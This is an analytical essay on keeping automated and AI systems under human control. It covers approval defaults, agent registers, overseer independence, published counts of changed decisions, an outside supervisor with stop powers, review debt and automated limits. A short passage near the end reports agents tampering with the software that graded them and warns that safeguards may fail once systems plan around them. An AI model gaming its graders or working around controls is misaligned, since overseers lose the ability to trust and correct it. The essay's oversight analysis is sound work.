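If an automated system can make a payment unless someone objects, a bad payment goes through when nobody reads the alert. If the system can pay only after someone approves, an overworked reviewer causes delay instead of harm. Flight controllers use a strict version of this approval rule before a rocket launch. The launch director asks each station in turn whether to go ahead, and any station can hold the launch by answering "no-go."

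Permission to run can also expire by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each AI agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

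A default of no fails if people approve requests without thinking. Claude Code waits for permission before risky steps, yet its users approved 93% of requests. Managers who dislike waiting will also press for batch approvals and automatic renewals. The company in the example could make blind approval slightly harder by asking the officer to enter the number of the delivery that the payment covers. This also slows down legitimate payments, so it makes sense only for payments that are large or hard to recover.

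### Pay, tenure and protection for those who refuse

If separating the finance officer's pay and job from the outcome raised her chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.9, the loop would stop 39% of bad payments, about as many as it would with a second, fully independent officer. The best field evidence for such a change is the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment of auditors was part of a package that cut false reporting by about 80%. Nobody has run a similar experiment on people who review automated systems.

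NASA requires an independent check of software that could endanger astronauts, done by a team with its own managers and budget. To find out whether an overseer is independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". A flat salary wouldn't be enough for them, since an overseer may also own shares in the company or hope to join the product team. They suggest fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before an overseer can take a job at the company.

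Protection for refusers covers what happens to people after they refuse. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull the *andon cord* to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. American rules give offshore oil workers a similar power to stop work, and they also protect nuclear workers who report safety concerns. These precedents show that organisations can run dangerous operations with such rules in force, but they don't show how often workers use the power when a deadline is close.

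An employer can get around the protection by finding another reason to punish an objector. OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the stated reason is the real one. Keeping objectors' names from the public and managers would help junior staff, although in a team of five everyone probably knows who objected.

### Published counts of changed decisions

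A company could publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged beforehand, and how many changed as a result. If it reported 200 decisions, 40 challenges and 12 changes, readers would learn that objections sometimes succeed, which they couldn't learn from a description of the review process. Managers who expect to publish these figures may also listen to objections more carefully.

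Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate such numbers as soon as they matter. A manager could add an obvious flaw to a proposal so that reviewers can have it removed, or record an objection after the decision and claim to have considered it. An outsider could therefore read a sample of the 12 cases with their original timestamps and check whether each change affected the risk or only the wording. A count of zero could mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewers were frightened. Comparing the count with the results of planted errors would help show which explanation is right.

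### An outside supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., October 2026) combines many of these remedies into a proposal for AI companies. Each company would state who inside it can stop a system, who is accountable for approving it, who outside checks the decision, what those outsiders can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that no one has done so.

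Each important decision would have a named owner and a record made before anyone acted on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. These records would cover the release decision and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because those choices can settle the outcome long before a launch meeting.

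The outside supervisor would be a team with the access of an employee, paid from a pool to which all participating companies contribute. The team could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power to stop anything. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people who hold a power may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

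The proposal's most original part is publishing both how long the company took to build each model and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope it had fixed beforehand. Suppose a company builds a new model every 60 days and its only review team needs 90 days for each. After 240 days the company has built four models and the team has finished reviewing two. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog *review debt*. They would have the company publish a rule on which questions it must resolve before it takes the next step. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, or that a long review is a good one.

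A company could publish its decision owners, its two times and its rule without anyone's agreement. Giving an outside party the power to stop the system would require a contract, and a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. To avoid penalising the first companies to sign, the binding parts would take effect only after a set number had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision would need a law.

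There is little evidence for these proposals. The article lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the annual testing of British coins, but describes them as illustrations, not proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The publication step is still worth trying because it takes little effort and could embarrass a company that has no answer. The outside stop is much less certain because it depends on companies giving up a power they have so far kept.

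### Whether naming people creates scapegoats

Named decision owners could become what Elish called moral crumple zones, taking the blame for a system that hundreds of people built. Fear of blame could also make them too cautious, like the surgeons Rosenbacke and colleagues mention who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

They reply that the record would name the owner but also preserve the evidence, the objections and other people's roles. After a serious failure, reviewers would judge the owner by how she decided, not by how things turned out. They would check whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. If she had, she could use the record to defend herself. They admit that this reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, and that some failures can't be traced to one person.

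The reply is convincing only if the company names the right person. At Cigna, the doctor's name was already on every refusal, and blaming him more would not have given him more time to read the file. The useful people to name would have been the executives who approved the list and the speed targets. A company can check its choice with the four premises. The named person is a scapegoat unless she could have seen the problem, recognised it and stopped it with bearable consequences for herself.

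### Whether more governance can mean less control

Most of these remedies add forms, registers or people, which could itself weaken control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that more regulation can leave an organisation with less practical control over complex AI systems. He describes four ways this might happen:

- Authority scatters across legal, risk, ethics and technology departments.
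- Committees appear that make the organisation look responsible but can't veto anything.
- Control moves to outside vendors, while the organisation remains accountable for the results.
- People with overlapping duties hesitate, or wait for each other, during an emergency.

Frimpong's account goes further than Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, because in it the added structure makes the organisation less able to act. Suppose five departments must all agree to suspend a faulty lending system, and each would independently agree 90% of the time. The suspension then goes ahead only 59% of the time. If the departments decide in turn and each takes four hours, the system runs for another 20 hours.

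Frimpong has not tested this hypothesis. He offers six propositions and some signs to look for, such as slow escalation and unclear veto rights, and says that inversion won't occur everywhere. The studies of American banks are at best weakly consistent with the hypothesis. New risk committees and officers did not measurably reduce risk, and moral licensing could also explain any increase. A proper test would need to separate inversion from reverse causation, since organisations with the most troublesome systems probably set up the most committees.

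Frimpong wants regulators to ask whether someone has the access and authority to intervene, and he recommends concentrating veto power. An organisation can follow this advice and still add independent reviewers if it lets several people stop a system and requires few of them to agree first. It could also time a stop drill before and after creating a new committee. If the stop takes longer and no more planted errors are found, the committee is probably doing harm.

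### Checking that the system still does the approved job

A decision right can also lose its purpose when the system's role or behaviour changes, even though the original approval still looks valid. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a company that approves a model for summarising documents and later uses it to rank them. A vendor's routine update can change a model's behaviour, and a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them once staff stop questioning its output.

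She recommends a *functional continuity review*, a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the company approved it. Suppose the lender's reviewer was meant to see each recommendation before the customer did, but two years later the sales team tells customers the software's answer immediately. The reviewer still has her file, her twenty minutes and her final say, but if she overturns an approval, the company now has to go back on what it told the customer.

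Such a review should take place on a set schedule, and also whenever the system is put to a new use or its model is updated. Simply having the system's owner fill in a form about whether anything has changed is a weak review, because it is easy to answer no. A reviewer would learn more by following a few recent decisions from start to finish and asking the people who used the output what they would have done without it. Erpenbach argues for this on practical grounds and doesn't report a trial of it.

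### Automated limits or no deployment

Green's doubts about human oversight suggest a more radical answer, which is to stop relying on the person. An automated limit could prevent the payment agent from sending more than a fixed sum to any new supplier. It would act in milliseconds, and fatigue and career concerns would not affect it. A cap on orders would be far more useful than an attentive supervisor in a failure like Knight Capital's.

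Limits work best against harms that engineers can describe in advance. A cap on large payments won't catch a false supplier who sends many small invoices. Somebody must also be able to change a limit, so the pressure moves from the person who approves payments to the person who sets the cap. Capable AI systems may also undermine the controls placed on them. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents tampered with the software that graded them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel has warned that safeguards may fail once systems can understand and plan around them.

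The other answer is to keep a system out of use if no check on it works. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach this conclusion for systems that act faster than people can respond, because letting such a system run already gives up control. They would treat letting it run as an irreversible decision, and would not allow it unless two people agreed to it beforehand.

The choice depends on how much harm remains after all the checks. Suppose a system would save $10 million a year but, on average once a year, attempts an action that would cost $100 million. The table assumes that the human check and an automated limit fail independently.

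| Checks in place | Share of attempts stopped | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human check from the first example | 22% | $78 million |
| Automated limit alone | 85% | $15 million |
| Limit and the original human check | 88% | $11.8 million |
| Limit and a human check with motive raised to 0.9 | 91% | $9.2 million |

Only the last arrangement costs less than the system saves, and the margin is small. Most of the reduction in cost comes from the limit, but without the improved human check the system would still cost more than it saves. The company should leave the system off if the limit and the officer relied on the same faulty data, because they would often fail together. It should also leave it off if the possible harm were deaths or something else that savings can't offset.

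Refusing to deploy a system has drawbacks, since the people who do the work now also make mistakes. Refusal also requires someone with the authority to say no before the system exists, when managers have already promised the savings and nobody can yet point to any harm.
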